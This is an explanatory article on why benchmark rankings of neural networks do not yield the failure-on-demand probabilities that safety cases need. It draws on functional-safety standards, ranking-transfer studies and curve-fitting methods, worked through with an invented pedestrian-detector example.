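# From Benchmark Rankings to Failure Probabilities for Neural Components

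## What does a safety argument need to know about a neural component, and what does a benchmark tell it?

A system is safety-critical if its failure can injure or kill people. Many such systems now contain a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from training examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. In a car with automatic emergency braking, for instance, a network searches camera images for pedestrians, and its output determines whether the car brakes. Before such a system goes into service, its maker normally has to present an assurance argument, or safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument is organised as a tree, with a main claim such as "The braking system is sufficiently safe" at the top. Narrower claims support the main claim, and test reports, proofs and field records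 support the narrower claims.

One of the narrower claims has to concern how often the network fails, because nobody can promise that it never will. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), perception systems built with machine learning "will never be perfect". Training data have gaps, annotators mislabel objects, and learning methods favour common cases over rare ones. Formal proof helps little, because it is unclear how to define "this image contains a car" in terms of pixels, and the methods that can certify narrower properties do not scale to large networks. Verification therefore has to rely on testing.

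The test result developers most often have is a benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of cases with known answers that developers use to compare models, and people mostly take a ranking from it. A ranking gives ordinal information, such as that model B is better than model A, but an assurance argument requires cardinal information, such as a failure rate of one in 10,000.

### Demands and failures

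The vocabulary for that amount comes from functional safety, the engineering of equipment that must act to prevent harm, and mainly from IEC 61508, the general standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission. The introductory guide to the standard (IEC, 2004) distinguishes what a safety function does from how likely it is to do it. The guide's example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. The safety function is to cut out the motor and stop the blade within one second when a cleaner lifts the cover by 5 mm. Its safety integrity is the likelihood that it works when somebody lifts the cover.

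A demand is an occasion on which the component must act correctly. One occurs each time the cover is lifted or, for emergency braking, each time a pedestrian enters the vehicle's path. The component's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that it does not act correctly on a demand drawn at random from its real use.

The pfd is useful because it converts directly into a rate of dangerous events. For a single layer of protection, the hazard rate equals the demand rate times the pfd (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025, *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*). A function that faces more demands therefore needs a lower pfd to keep the same hazard rate. In the paper's case study, a valve must open when gas pressure builds up in a flare system. The valve's safety function may fail on 5 in 1,000 demands if there are two demands a year, but on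 5 in 10,000 if there are twenty.

The words "from its real use" in the definition refer to the component's operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the demands it will meet in use. For example, the profile includes how often pedestrians appear at night, in rain, or from behind a parked van. If the profile changes, the pfd changes too, even if the component stays the same.

### Why a fixed fault has a probability

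A hardware engineer may find it odd to give a network a probability of failure at all. The 61508 Association's *Reliability and Availability* (2024) describes the accepted hardware model, in which parts break at random, at a constant rate λ throughout their useful life. If nobody notices the failure, the part stays broken until the next test, on average for half the test interval T. The probability that it is broken when a demand arrives, its pfd, is therefore about λT/2. A sensor that breaks on average once in a million hours and is tested once a year has a pfd of about 0.4%, and testing it twice as often halves that figure.

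A trained network does not wear out. Unless it is retrained or has random outputs, it gives the same answer to the same image every time. Its faults are systematic. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on workplace safety, traces such faults to errors in specification and design that make a system fail on, among other things, "some particular combination of inputs". Ordinary software has them too. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, recalls that many engineers in the 1980s distrusted programmable controllers partly because a software fault could stay hidden for long periods until specific operating conditions triggered it. Neither the periodic test that finds a dead sensor nor an identical second copy of the network given the same image protects against such a fault.

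But the inputs still arrive at random. Suppose a deterministic detector misses every pedestrian who carries an open umbrella at dusk, and never misses anyone else. If one demand in 20,000 involves an open umbrella at dusk, a randomly drawn demand has a 1 in 20,000 chance of triggering the fault, and that is the pfd. In a rainier city, where one demand in 2,000 is of this kind, the same detector's pfd is ten times higher.

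Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, express the idea as a sum over all possible inputs x. In slightly simplified notation:

pfd = Σₓ fail(x) × OP(x)

Here fail(x) is 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right, and OP(x) is the probability that x turns up under the operational profile. The only randomness is in which x turns up. Over an infinite run of independently drawn demands, the sum equals the share on which the network fails.

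Safety engineers have long disputed whether such probabilities make sense for software, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. The standards rely on numbers mainly for hardware. Lundteigen remarks that reliability calculations cannot always include systematic faults, and the standards address these faults largely by requiring more rigour in development. The failures that matter most in a neural component are of the kind that the established calculations were not designed to cover.

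### How small the numbers are

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a band of tolerable failure probabilities. Intertek (2026), a testing and certification company, reproduces the bands from the 2010 edition of the standard. Lundteigen and colleagues give the same limits for IEC 61511, the standard's offshoot for the process industry.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | As odds | Dangerous failures per hour |
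|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Each band includes its lower limit and excludes its upper one. The per-demand figures apply to functions that face no more than one demand a year. For functions with more frequent demands, IEC 61508 uses failures per hour, while IEC 61511 allows either measure. Cars have their own standard, ISO 26262, which is adapted from IEC 61508, so for a pedestrian detector the table gives only a sense of scale.

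The bands also rate a whole safety function, from sensor to brake, so a detector gets only part of the allowance. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) works out the component's part by listing hazards systematically and tracing each one back through a fault tree, a diagram of which failures combine to cause it.

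### Two detectors and a ranking

In an invented example, a carmaker needs a pedestrian detector for emergency braking. Its probability of failure on demand (pfd) must be at most 1 in 10,000, and the assessor wants 95% confidence in that bound. A 95% confidence bound is a limit calculated from data by a procedure that gives a correct limit in 95% of repetitions. The confidence level therefore describes the evidence about the pfd, which is itself a property of the detector in its operating environment. On a benchmark of 10,000 images, detector B scores 99% and detector A scores 98%, so B ranks first. Detector A is already in service, and its field record supports a pfd of at most 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence. Detector B is new and has no field record.

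The requirement is exactly at the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4, and A's record falls short of it by a factor of ten. Can B's first place on the benchmark make up the difference?

On its own it cannot, because B's first place is compatible with any pair of failure rates in which B's is the lower:

| B's failure rate | A's failure rate | B's expected failures in 10,000 demands | Does B meet the requirement? |
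|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 100 | No |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 1 | Yes, just |
| 20% | 40% | 2,000 | No |

The ranking is the same in every row, and B always fails half as often as A. A buyer who knew this ratio still would not know whether B is fit for the car. That judgement requires at least one absolute figure from outside the ranking. Here, A's field record provides one, and it is strong evidence against the first and last rows, where A fails far more often than once in 1,000 demands. Rankings tend to carry over to new data better than scores do, so they are a reasonable guide to choosing between A and B, but not to deciding whether to fit either one to a car.

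### What the benchmark's 1% is a rate of

A benchmark also gives an error rate. B got 100 of 10,000 images wrong, or 1%. That estimate is fairly precise for images of that kind: if they are independent draws, the 95% interval is roughly 0.8% to 1.2%. If 1% were its pfd, the top-ranked detector would be at the edge of SIL 1, at a hundred times the pfd it is allowed.

That reading is wrong because the 1% is a rate for the benchmark's images. Whoever assembled them may have wanted variety, difficulty, or pictures that were easy to license, and none of those aims reproduces OP(x). B's failure rate in use could therefore be lower or higher than 1%. A collection heavy with night scenes can overstate the failure rate of a car that mostly drives by day, and the umbrella fault adds nothing to the measured rate if the collection has no umbrellas.

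A benchmark's error rate is also measured against the benchmark's own labels, which can be wrong. The National Academies list missing boxes, badly placed boxes and wrong class names among the mistakes that human annotators make in training data, and test images need the same kind of annotation. A few such mistakes hardly matter when the measured accuracy is 99%, but they swamp the measurement when the required error rate is 1 in 10,000. If annotators mislabel one image in 500, a flawless detector will appear to make about 20 errors in 10,000 images, where the requirement allows one.

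The benchmark also defines errors in its own way, so a false alarm, an inaccurate outline and a missed child may each count as one mistake. The 61508 Association distinguishes dangerous failures, in which a function cannot perform its safety duty, from "safe" failures, which only shut the plant down. For emergency braking, the probability of failure on demand (pfd) covers pedestrians whom the detector misses or finds too late. Braking for an obstacle that isn't there is a separate hazard on a motorway and needs its own requirement.

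The unit differs as well. Zhao and colleagues, who write about image classifiers in general, treat each camera image as a demand. Dong and colleagues use a separate term, the probability of misclassification per random input, and for a braking system the separate term is the safer habit, because a pedestrian who steps off the kerb appears in a whole run of images. Say that the car has ten images in which to react, and that the detector errs on 1% of images:

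- If a single correct image is enough to trigger the brakes, and errors strike images independently, the detector fails on a demand only when it errs ten times running. The chance of that is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰.
- If errors go by pedestrian, so that the detector misses a given person in all ten images or in none, it fails on 1% of demands.
- If the system needs all ten images to be correct, and errors are again independent, it fails on 1 − 0.99¹⁰ of demands, about 9.6%.

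The same error rate per image is therefore compatible with almost no failures per demand and with nearly one in ten. The first figure assumes that errors are independent, which is hard to believe because successive images show the same person in the same light, so errors will tend to come in runs. Since one error rate per image is compatible with such different failure rates per demand, detector A can err on 1 benchmark image in 50 and have a field record that supports at most 1 failure in 1,000 demands.

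### Benchmarks built for safety

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks whose stated purpose is safety. Many of its examples concern language models and harms such as toxic text, social bias and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), so the review applies to pedestrian detectors only by analogy.

The team searched machine-learning, language-processing and AI-ethics venues by keyword, filtered the results by abstract, and coded the benchmarks in batches. They found no new patterns after 160 benchmarks, but continued to 210 as a check. For each benchmark, they recorded which risks it covers, how it quantifies them, and what connects its scores to the real world. Two members first coded ten benchmarks to align their judgements. The whole team then divided up the benchmarks, and a second member checked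 each coding.

They found that 170 of the 210 (81%) test only predefined risks, mostly with predetermined triggers. Another 33 search for new forms of risks that people already anticipate, and 2 look for wholly unforeseen behaviour. Pass/fail proportions are the main or only measure in 166 (79%). Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. Yu and colleagues call the exact counts indicative trends, which seems right, since the sample was coded by hand and not meant to be random.

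The 79% is less of a problem than it sounds, because a pfd is also a pass/fail proportion. But the result depends on which cases are counted, and prompts that a research team wrote or selected do not occur at the frequencies of real use. Yu and colleagues therefore advise developers to write "observed frequency" or "sample proportion" instead of "probability". Similarly, the braking requirement does not need a severity scale, because its definition of failure already specifies what goes wrong. A chatbot whose failures range from rudeness to weapons advice has no such definition, so a single failure rate would combine harms too different to add together.

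The 81% figure is more serious for an assurance argument. A fixed list of known triggers leaves out faults that nobody thought of, such as the umbrella at dusk.

Yu and colleagues also suggest treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in deployment and adding a safety margin. The rates are lower bounds only if real use is at least as hard as the test. A benchmark full of hostile prompts can overstate failures in ordinary use many times over. Their own method implies this, because it weights failures by how common each kind of request is. Until someone establishes how the test cases relate to the operational profile, a benchmark's error rate does not give an upper or lower bound on the probability of failure on demand (pfd).

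## Why do model rankings carry over to new data when error rates do not?

Researchers usually check whether a ranking carries over by collecting a second set of test cases and running the same models on both sets. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for two image-classification benchmarks in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* CIFAR-10 contains tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, and ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes. The team used the original image sources and labelling instructions to assemble 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They then used the new images to test models trained on the original training sets.

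Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Even a small drop in accuracy can be a large rise in failures. The top CIFAR-10 model went from 98.4% to 95.5%, so its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. The order of the models hardly changed, as a selection from the ImageNet results shows:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
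|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

PNASNet and NASNet, which moved the most, were within half a point of each other to begin with.

Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy dropped because the new images were slightly harder. Chance cannot explain the drops, because the sampling error with 10,000 images is at most about one point. Overfitting was another possible cause, since developers had tuned their models against the same test images for almost a decade. But overfitting should have made the newest models lose the most accuracy, because they had the most tuning behind them, and they tended to lose the least.

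Small changes in how images are selected can make a test set harder. "Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" reports results on three test sets drawn from the same pool, each with a different rule for the share of paid annotators who had to agree that an image showed its class. Wrongly labelled images were removed from all three. When average agreement was 93%, models scored 2 points higher than on the original test. At 85% they scored 3 points lower, and at 73% they scored 12 points lower. This 14-point range is about as wide as the gap between the best and worst of the networks that came after AlexNet.

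Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, objected that the rebuilt test set shared too much with the old one. Both used the same image source, classes, labelling procedure and trained models, any of which might have preserved the ranking. They built a dataset as unlike ImageNet as they could, matching only its scale. Its 1,000 classes do not overlap with ImageNet's, and its images come from a web crawl. Software chose the images by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions, and nobody checked the labels. They trained nine well-known network architectures from scratch on this dataset, giving each the same tuning budget so that they could not bias the result towards the ranking they expected.

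The nine architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, although their accuracies fell from a range of 57–85% to roughly 40–60%. Each network was trained on the new data, so this is evidence about architectures rather than about particular trained networks. A carmaker that installs a trained detector and leaves it fixed is closer to the situation Recht and colleagues studied.

Salaudeen and Hardt also found that relative accuracy carried over, with the best network about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets. But the ratio of AlexNet's error rate to the best network's fell from almost 3 on ImageNet (43% versus 15%) to about 1.5 on ImageNot (about 60% versus 40%). So even if detector B remains better than detector A on the road, a carmaker cannot assume that A will still make twice as many errors.

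Hardt (2025) concludes that rankings, rather than measured accuracies, are "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks", but limits this claim to the ImageNet era. Benchmarks for language models often combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding weak models to such a benchmark can change the order of the top models.

### How to measure agreement

Three statistics recur in this research. Two compare orders and one compares amounts.

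- Spearman's ρ (rho) is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks instead of scores. Without ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1), where n is the number of models and d is the number of places each one moves.
- Kendall's τ (tau) counts pairs. If C pairs of models stand in the same order in both rankings and D pairs stand in opposite orders, then τ = (C − D) / (C + D), again without ties.
- R² measures how well predicted scores ŷ match actual scores y. It equals 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)², where ȳ is the average actual score. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average for every model.

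Suppose five models score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on one test, and two neighbours in the ranking swap places on a second test. Nine of the ten pairs of models keep their order and one does not, so Kendall's τ is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80. In general, the share of pairs that keep their order is (τ + 1)/2, which here is 90%. Spearman's ρ is 0.90 for the same swap, and it is usually higher than τ.

Now suppose the second test predicts the right order but puts every score 10 points too low. Both ρ and τ equal 1, but R² is 0.5. If every score is 20 points too low, ρ and τ are still 1, but R² falls to −1.

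Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, found the same pattern in agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. The data covered eight benchmarks, more than 70 model configurations and 33 scaffolds, the programs around a model that manage its tools, memory and retries. Because testing agents is expensive, Ndzomga asked whether a subset of a benchmark's tasks could stand in for the whole. Ndzomga selected tasks using the results of some agents, then predicted the full-benchmark scores of held-out agents. In the results below, the first figure is for the best task-selection method on each benchmark, and the figure in brackets is the average over methods.

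| Agents held out | ρ | τ | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.95 (0.91) | 0.85 (0.79) | 0.90 (0.74) |
| One at a time, same scaffold | 0.96 (0.86) | 0.87 (0.74) | 0.89 (0.65) |
| Later submissions | 0.90 (0.85) | 0.81 (0.73) | 0.71 (0.52) |
| All agents with one scaffold | 0.92 (0.87) | 0.80 (0.73) | 0.65 (0.50) |
| A random fifth | 0.90 (0.86) | 0.84 (0.79) | 0.54 (0.46) |

Rank correlation (ρ) stays between 0.90 and 0.96 while R² falls from 0.90 to 0.54. Even at the lowest Kendall's τ, 0.80, 90% of pairs are in the right order. On one web-navigation benchmark, R² turned negative for unfamiliar scaffolds while ρ remained above 0.90.

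There are two reasons to read these numbers cautiously. First, the selected tasks are part of the full benchmark, so some agreement is built in, and the study does not test whether the ranking holds outside the benchmark. Second, the lowest R² comes from random splits, in which nothing about the agents changes systematically. On the smallest benchmark, a random fifth of the agents is about three, so part of the fall in R² is probably small-sample noise.

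### What keeps the order in place

One candidate explanation is that new data are harder or easier for all models at once. Recht and colleagues give a simple model of this. Each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill s, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them. If difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

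where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. Since μ and σ belong to the test set, they are the same for every classifier, and the one with more skill wins on every test set. Applied to the two detectors, with average difficulty moved up or down so that the quantity inside Φ changes by 1, the formula gives:

| Test images | B's error rate | A's error rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
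| Harder | 9.2% | 14.6% | 1.6 |
| Benchmark | 1% | 2% | 2.0 |
| Easier | 0.04% | 0.11% | 2.6 |

B leads in every row, yet its error rate varies about 200-fold. Recht and colleagues offer the model as an illustration, not as the true explanation, but it reproduces what they saw, including the nearly linear relationship between old and new accuracies. Its main assumption is that one scale of difficulty applies to all models, so inputs that are hard for A are also hard for B.

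That assumption is more plausible if similar models fail on similar inputs. The effect on rankings follows from the definition of the probability of failure on demand (pfd) as a sum over inputs. Subtracting B's sum from A's gives

pfd(A) − pfd(B) = Σₓ [fail_A(x) − fail_B(x)] × OP(x)

Inputs on which both detectors fail or both succeed contribute nothing to the difference between their probabilities of failure on demand (pfds). The detectors' ranking therefore depends only on the inputs where they disagree, whereas each detector's own pfd depends on all its failures. In the extreme case, A fails on every input where B fails and on some others, so B is at least as good under every operational profile, whatever the two failure rates are. There is little direct evidence for this explanation. Recht and colleagues remark that the convolutional networks (the standard type of image classifier at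 the time) shared many errors on CIFAR-10, but they do not measure how much this stabilised the ranking.

Wrong labels can also affect all models alike. If annotators mislabel 5% of images at random, every good model loses about 5 points and the order stays the same. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a summary of work in Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that researchers there proved that noisy labels do not prevent reliable ranking. When annotators are unreliable, collecting only one label per image is optimal for ranking. It is a poor choice for measuring a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, because a few wrong labels can outnumber the real failures. A test designed to rank models well may therefore be worse at measuring how often they fail.

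### What each inference has to assume

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, turn these observations into an argument about evidence. They borrow from validity theory, which psychologists developed to work out what one may conclude from a test score. A benchmark result supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions, and each step away from the benchmark adds more of them:

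- *Generalisation* goes from the test images to other images of the same kind. It is enough that the test images are independent of the model, come as independent draws from one distribution, and are numerous.
- *Extrapolation* goes to other datasets. Performance has to be stable across them, and across different ways of scoring it.
- *Conceptualisation* goes to the task itself, such as "image classification". The benchmark has to capture what matters about the task.
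- *Decision* goes from performance to action. The decision rule has to reflect the real costs and benefits, treat groups fairly, and do no wider harm.

Rankings carry over to new data under a weaker assumption than scores do. If a model with score s on the benchmark has score g(s) on new data, then carrying the score over requires assuming that g(s) is close to s, which the rebuilt test sets contradict. A ranking carries over as long as g is increasing and is the same for all the models compared. Freiesleben and Zezulka judge that the evidence from ImageNet seriously weakens the case for extrapolating scores but supports extrapolating rankings.

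Ndzomga likewise notes that shifting or stretching a scale preserves the order, and adds that we can rank agents on a benchmark without assuming that the benchmark measures the intended ability. That is right for a claim about the benchmark itself, but a claim that the order will hold elsewhere still requires a common g.

Validity theorists recommend narrowing a conclusion when the evidence for one of its assumptions is weak. Someone studying whether computer vision is progressing can do this by claiming only that newer models rank higher. An assessor does not have this option, because the evidence must show that the component meets the requirement of at most 1 failure in 10,000 demands.

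### Where rankings do not carry over

Rankings can also fail to carry over. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) ranked 23 language models on four commonsense reasoning benchmarks and on revised versions of each. It compared these rankings with the models' rankings on eight tasks that require the same kind of reasoning in richer contexts, such as tracking a character's false belief or recognising sarcasm.

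Ranked by accuracy, models moved an average of 5.7 to 6.3 places between the benchmark and task rankings, depending on the benchmark. They moved 6.4 to 7.3 places when ranked by macro-F1, which gives each answer category equal weight. Shuffling 23 models at random would move them about 7.7 places on average, so the benchmark rankings were not much better than a shuffle. Average ρ was between 0.08 and 0.38, and the top three models on a benchmark typically included about one of the top three on a task.

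Small samples explain some of this. One task had 31 items and another had 60. With 31 items, a model's score has a standard error of up to 9 points, which is enough by itself to change the ranking. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. One benchmark predicted the order of models on the false-belief task well (ρ = 0.88), but the correlation was negative for some other tasks. Rankings transferred more consistently between versions of the same test than to different tasks, and most of the revised benchmarks kept the order of the originals.

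The evidence from images is similar. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) took 19 ImageNet models and trained each further on six practical datasets, including satellite images, leaf diseases and camera-trap photographs. Overall, models with better ImageNet accuracy generally did better on these datasets. Among models above 70% on ImageNet, the correlation was only 0.05 to 0.44, and on four of the six datasets, better ImageNet models brought little or no gain. On one of the four, a dataset for grading eye disease, competition entrants had done better with extra data and other changes, so the models had not reached a ceiling. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) compared 500 randomly sampled network designs, trained from scratch on each dataset. According to Fang and colleagues, it found a poor correlation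 with ImageNet accuracy.

A ranking can also change when models are tested on different items from the same benchmark. Kovatchev and Lease (2024), in *Benchmark Transparency*, sorted the items of two language benchmarks by properties such as difficulty and ambiguity, and split each benchmark into ten groups for each property. They scored 125 models on one benchmark's groups and 10 models on the other's. Both the scores and the order of the models changed more than they would under random resampling.

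A ranking is most trustworthy when the models differ widely in quality and the new task resembles the old one. Models near the top of a leaderboard are often too close to separate. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) compared all 45 pairs of the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs. Huang required a gap of at least 2 points and a 95% interval that excluded zero, and found 39 pairs unresolved and 5 stable. After Huang corrected for making many comparisons at once, no pair was resolved.

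Detector B does not have this problem, because its one-point lead over 10,000 images is nearly six standard errors. It is almost certainly better than A on images like those in the benchmark. A different mix of images could reverse the lead. Suppose that 10% of the benchmark's images show night scenes, that B errs on 0.2% of day images and 8.2% of night images, and that A errs on 2% of both. The overall benchmark error rates are still 1% for B and 2% for A, but A is the better detector if night scenes make up more than 22.5% of images in use.

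Huang proposes measuring this fragility by the sign-flip radius, the smallest change in the mix of cases that would erase a lead. The size of a change is the share of cases taken from some categories plus the share given to others. Here, moving 12.5 percentage points from day to night erases the lead, so the radius is 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25. If B were better in every category, the radius would be infinite. Calculating the radius requires results by category, not just an overall score.

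### Average errors and dangerous errors

A model with a lower average error can still make more dangerous errors. Counting only dangerous errors means reweighting the benchmark so that all other errors have zero weight. If 40 of B's 100 benchmark errors were missed pedestrians in the vehicle's path, while A's 200 errors included 20 such misses and 180 false alarms and badly drawn outlines, B would rank ahead of A on the benchmark but behind it on dangerous errors. B would be sure to keep its lead only if A also missed every pedestrian that B misses.

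None of the studies that found stable rankings weighted errors by the harm they would do, so it is largely an open question whether rankings would stay stable under such weighting. The nearest evidence is from Ndzomga, who ranked agents on only the hardest tasks. That ranking agreed poorly with the full ranking (ρ = 0.64), because nearly every agent failed those tasks and the scores barely differed. Hard tasks are not necessarily dangerous ones, but reliable detectors are also difficult to tell apart, because nearly all of them pass nearly every case.

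The information a test case gives about a model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. It is greatest at p = 0.5 and 2,500 times smaller at p = 0.9999. Ndzomga therefore recommends keeping only tasks that 30–70% of past attempts solved, which cuts benchmarks by 44–70% and ranks agents well. The discarded tasks include those that almost every agent completes, but a braking system must avoid even rare failures on cases that seem easy.

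With failures this rare, a test on 10,000 images cannot reliably show even which model is better. Suppose that B's true miss rate is 1 pedestrian in 10,000 and A's is 2 in 10,000, and that their failures are independent. On a test of 10,000 pedestrians, B would come out ahead about 61% of the time, A would come out ahead 18% of the time, and they would tie 21% of the time.

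## Can a rank or rating be converted into a failure rate by fitting a curve?

When failures are too rare to count, a developer can measure a model where it fails often, fit a curve, and extend the curve to where it rarely fails. Researchers have fitted such curves to accuracies on pairs of datasets, head-to-head comparisons, the difficulty of test items, and the length of tasks. To give a failure rate, each curve needs a scale, which a ranking doesn't provide, and an assumed shape.

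### Straight lines between datasets

Recht and colleagues tested models on old and new test images and found a nearly linear relationship between the two accuracies. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern elsewhere in *Accuracy on the Line*, using more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted each model's accuracy on held-out images of the kind it had trained on against its accuracy on images of another kind. For most pairs of datasets, the points fell close to a line, a pattern now called "accuracy on the line".

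The line is straight only on stretched axes. Miller and colleagues passed each accuracy through the probit transform Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which spreads the range from 0 to 100% over the whole number line. The fit is then

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = m × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + c

The linear fit was very close for a remade CIFAR-10 test (R² = 0.997) and for satellite images from later years (0.984). It was weaker for wildlife photographs from new camera positions, where R² was 0.88 among models pretrained on ImageNet and 0.54 among models that were not. On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data only moved it along the line.

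The slope m and intercept c set the scale. Under the difficulty model of Recht and colleagues, with 1 for the original dataset and 2 for the new one, they are

m = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and c = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1)

So the slope depends on how widely difficulty varies in each dataset, and the intercept depends on the difference between their average difficulties. The original dataset alone is not enough to estimate either value. Estimating them requires several models with known accuracies on both datasets, or a method that uses unlabelled data and makes further assumptions.

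The carmaker has a road record for only one detector, A. Suppose, generously, that A's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is exactly 1 in 1,000, and that one line can connect errors per benchmark image to failures per demand on the road. The line then has to pass through A's point, but its slope is still free:

| Assumed slope | B's estimated pfd |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 16 in 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 6 in 10,000 |
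| 1 | 4 in 10,000 |
| 2.3 | 1 in 10,000 |

B meets the requirement only if the slope is at least 2.3. Under the difficulty model, a slope that large would mean that difficulty varies much more among the benchmark's images than among demands on the road.

### Where the line breaks or slopes the wrong way

Researchers have produced a negative slope, and they have also found datasets with no useful line. Miller and colleagues themselves reported one such case, in which models checked tissue slides for breast cancer. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from hospitals in their training data scored between about 50%, which is no better than guessing, and 95% on slides from a new hospital. The spread remained after each model's results were averaged over ten training runs. Strong data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) reduced the spread but did not eliminate it.

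Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, made the slope negative by corrupting training labels. They used satellite images in which the geographic region was a misleading clue to the right answer, gave each label a 50% chance of corruption, and trained more than 400 models. Among models that completely memorised the corrupted labels, those with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy on new data. The slope stayed positive when the labels were clean, even with the misleading clue, or when training stopped before the models had fully memorised the labels.

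They argue that a model has to rely on irrelevant features to memorise wrong labels, and that those features change in new data. In a simplified linear setting, more training data made the problem worse because it also brought more wrong labels. The experiment corrupted half the labels, far more than a careful annotation team would get wrong, so it demonstrates a mechanism, but a carmaker can't use it to estimate how likely that mechanism is.

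A line that fits a whole dataset well can also hide a large part of the data where the slope is negative. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded which new images each model classified correctly, then searched for the subset on which accuracy had the lowest correlation with accuracy on familiar data. On 71,433 chest X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. On 6,122 wildlife photographs, it was 0.89 overall but −0.77 on a subset of 1,000, which contained more partly hidden animals and infrared pictures.

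A search for negative correlations tends to find some by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues used separate models for the search and the final test. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the images misclassified most often had almost no correlation, so general difficulty does not explain the negative correlations. The results varied by dataset, and in one collection of photographs, paintings and sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation held only 6% of the images.

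*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that the lines appear because the usual test sets leave out harmful shifts in misleading clues. If so, a good fit on existing datasets is weak evidence that a line will hold on the road. The overall line still works, despite the subsets, for anyone whose demands have the same mix as the full dataset. But a car sold in a darker country may meet more of the demands on which the model with the better benchmark score detects less well.

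### Pairwise ratings

Some leaderboards for chatbots use votes instead of test scores. People see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A common way to turn the votes into ratings is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor i a rating rᵢ, and

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)))

The Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players, uses the same curve in other units:

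P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400))

A model with a 100-point Elo lead is expected to win 64% of comparisons, and one with a 400-point lead is expected to win 91%. These predictions depend only on the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 to every rating changes none of them. A group of excellent models can therefore have the same ratings as a group of poor ones. A model can also win a comparison with a wrong answer.

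A competitor with a known failure rate could anchor the scale, but only under strict conditions. Say that a detector wins a comparison when it handles a demand correctly and the other does not, and that all other comparisons are ties and do not count. If the detectors fail independently, the odds that B wins are

[p_A / (1 − p_A)] / [p_B / (1 − p_B)]

where p_A and p_B are their failure rates. The benchmark rates of 2% and 1% give odds of about 2.02 to 1, which is a lead of 122 Elo points. Rates of 0.02% and 0.01% would give 120 points, almost the same lead with a hundredth of the failures.

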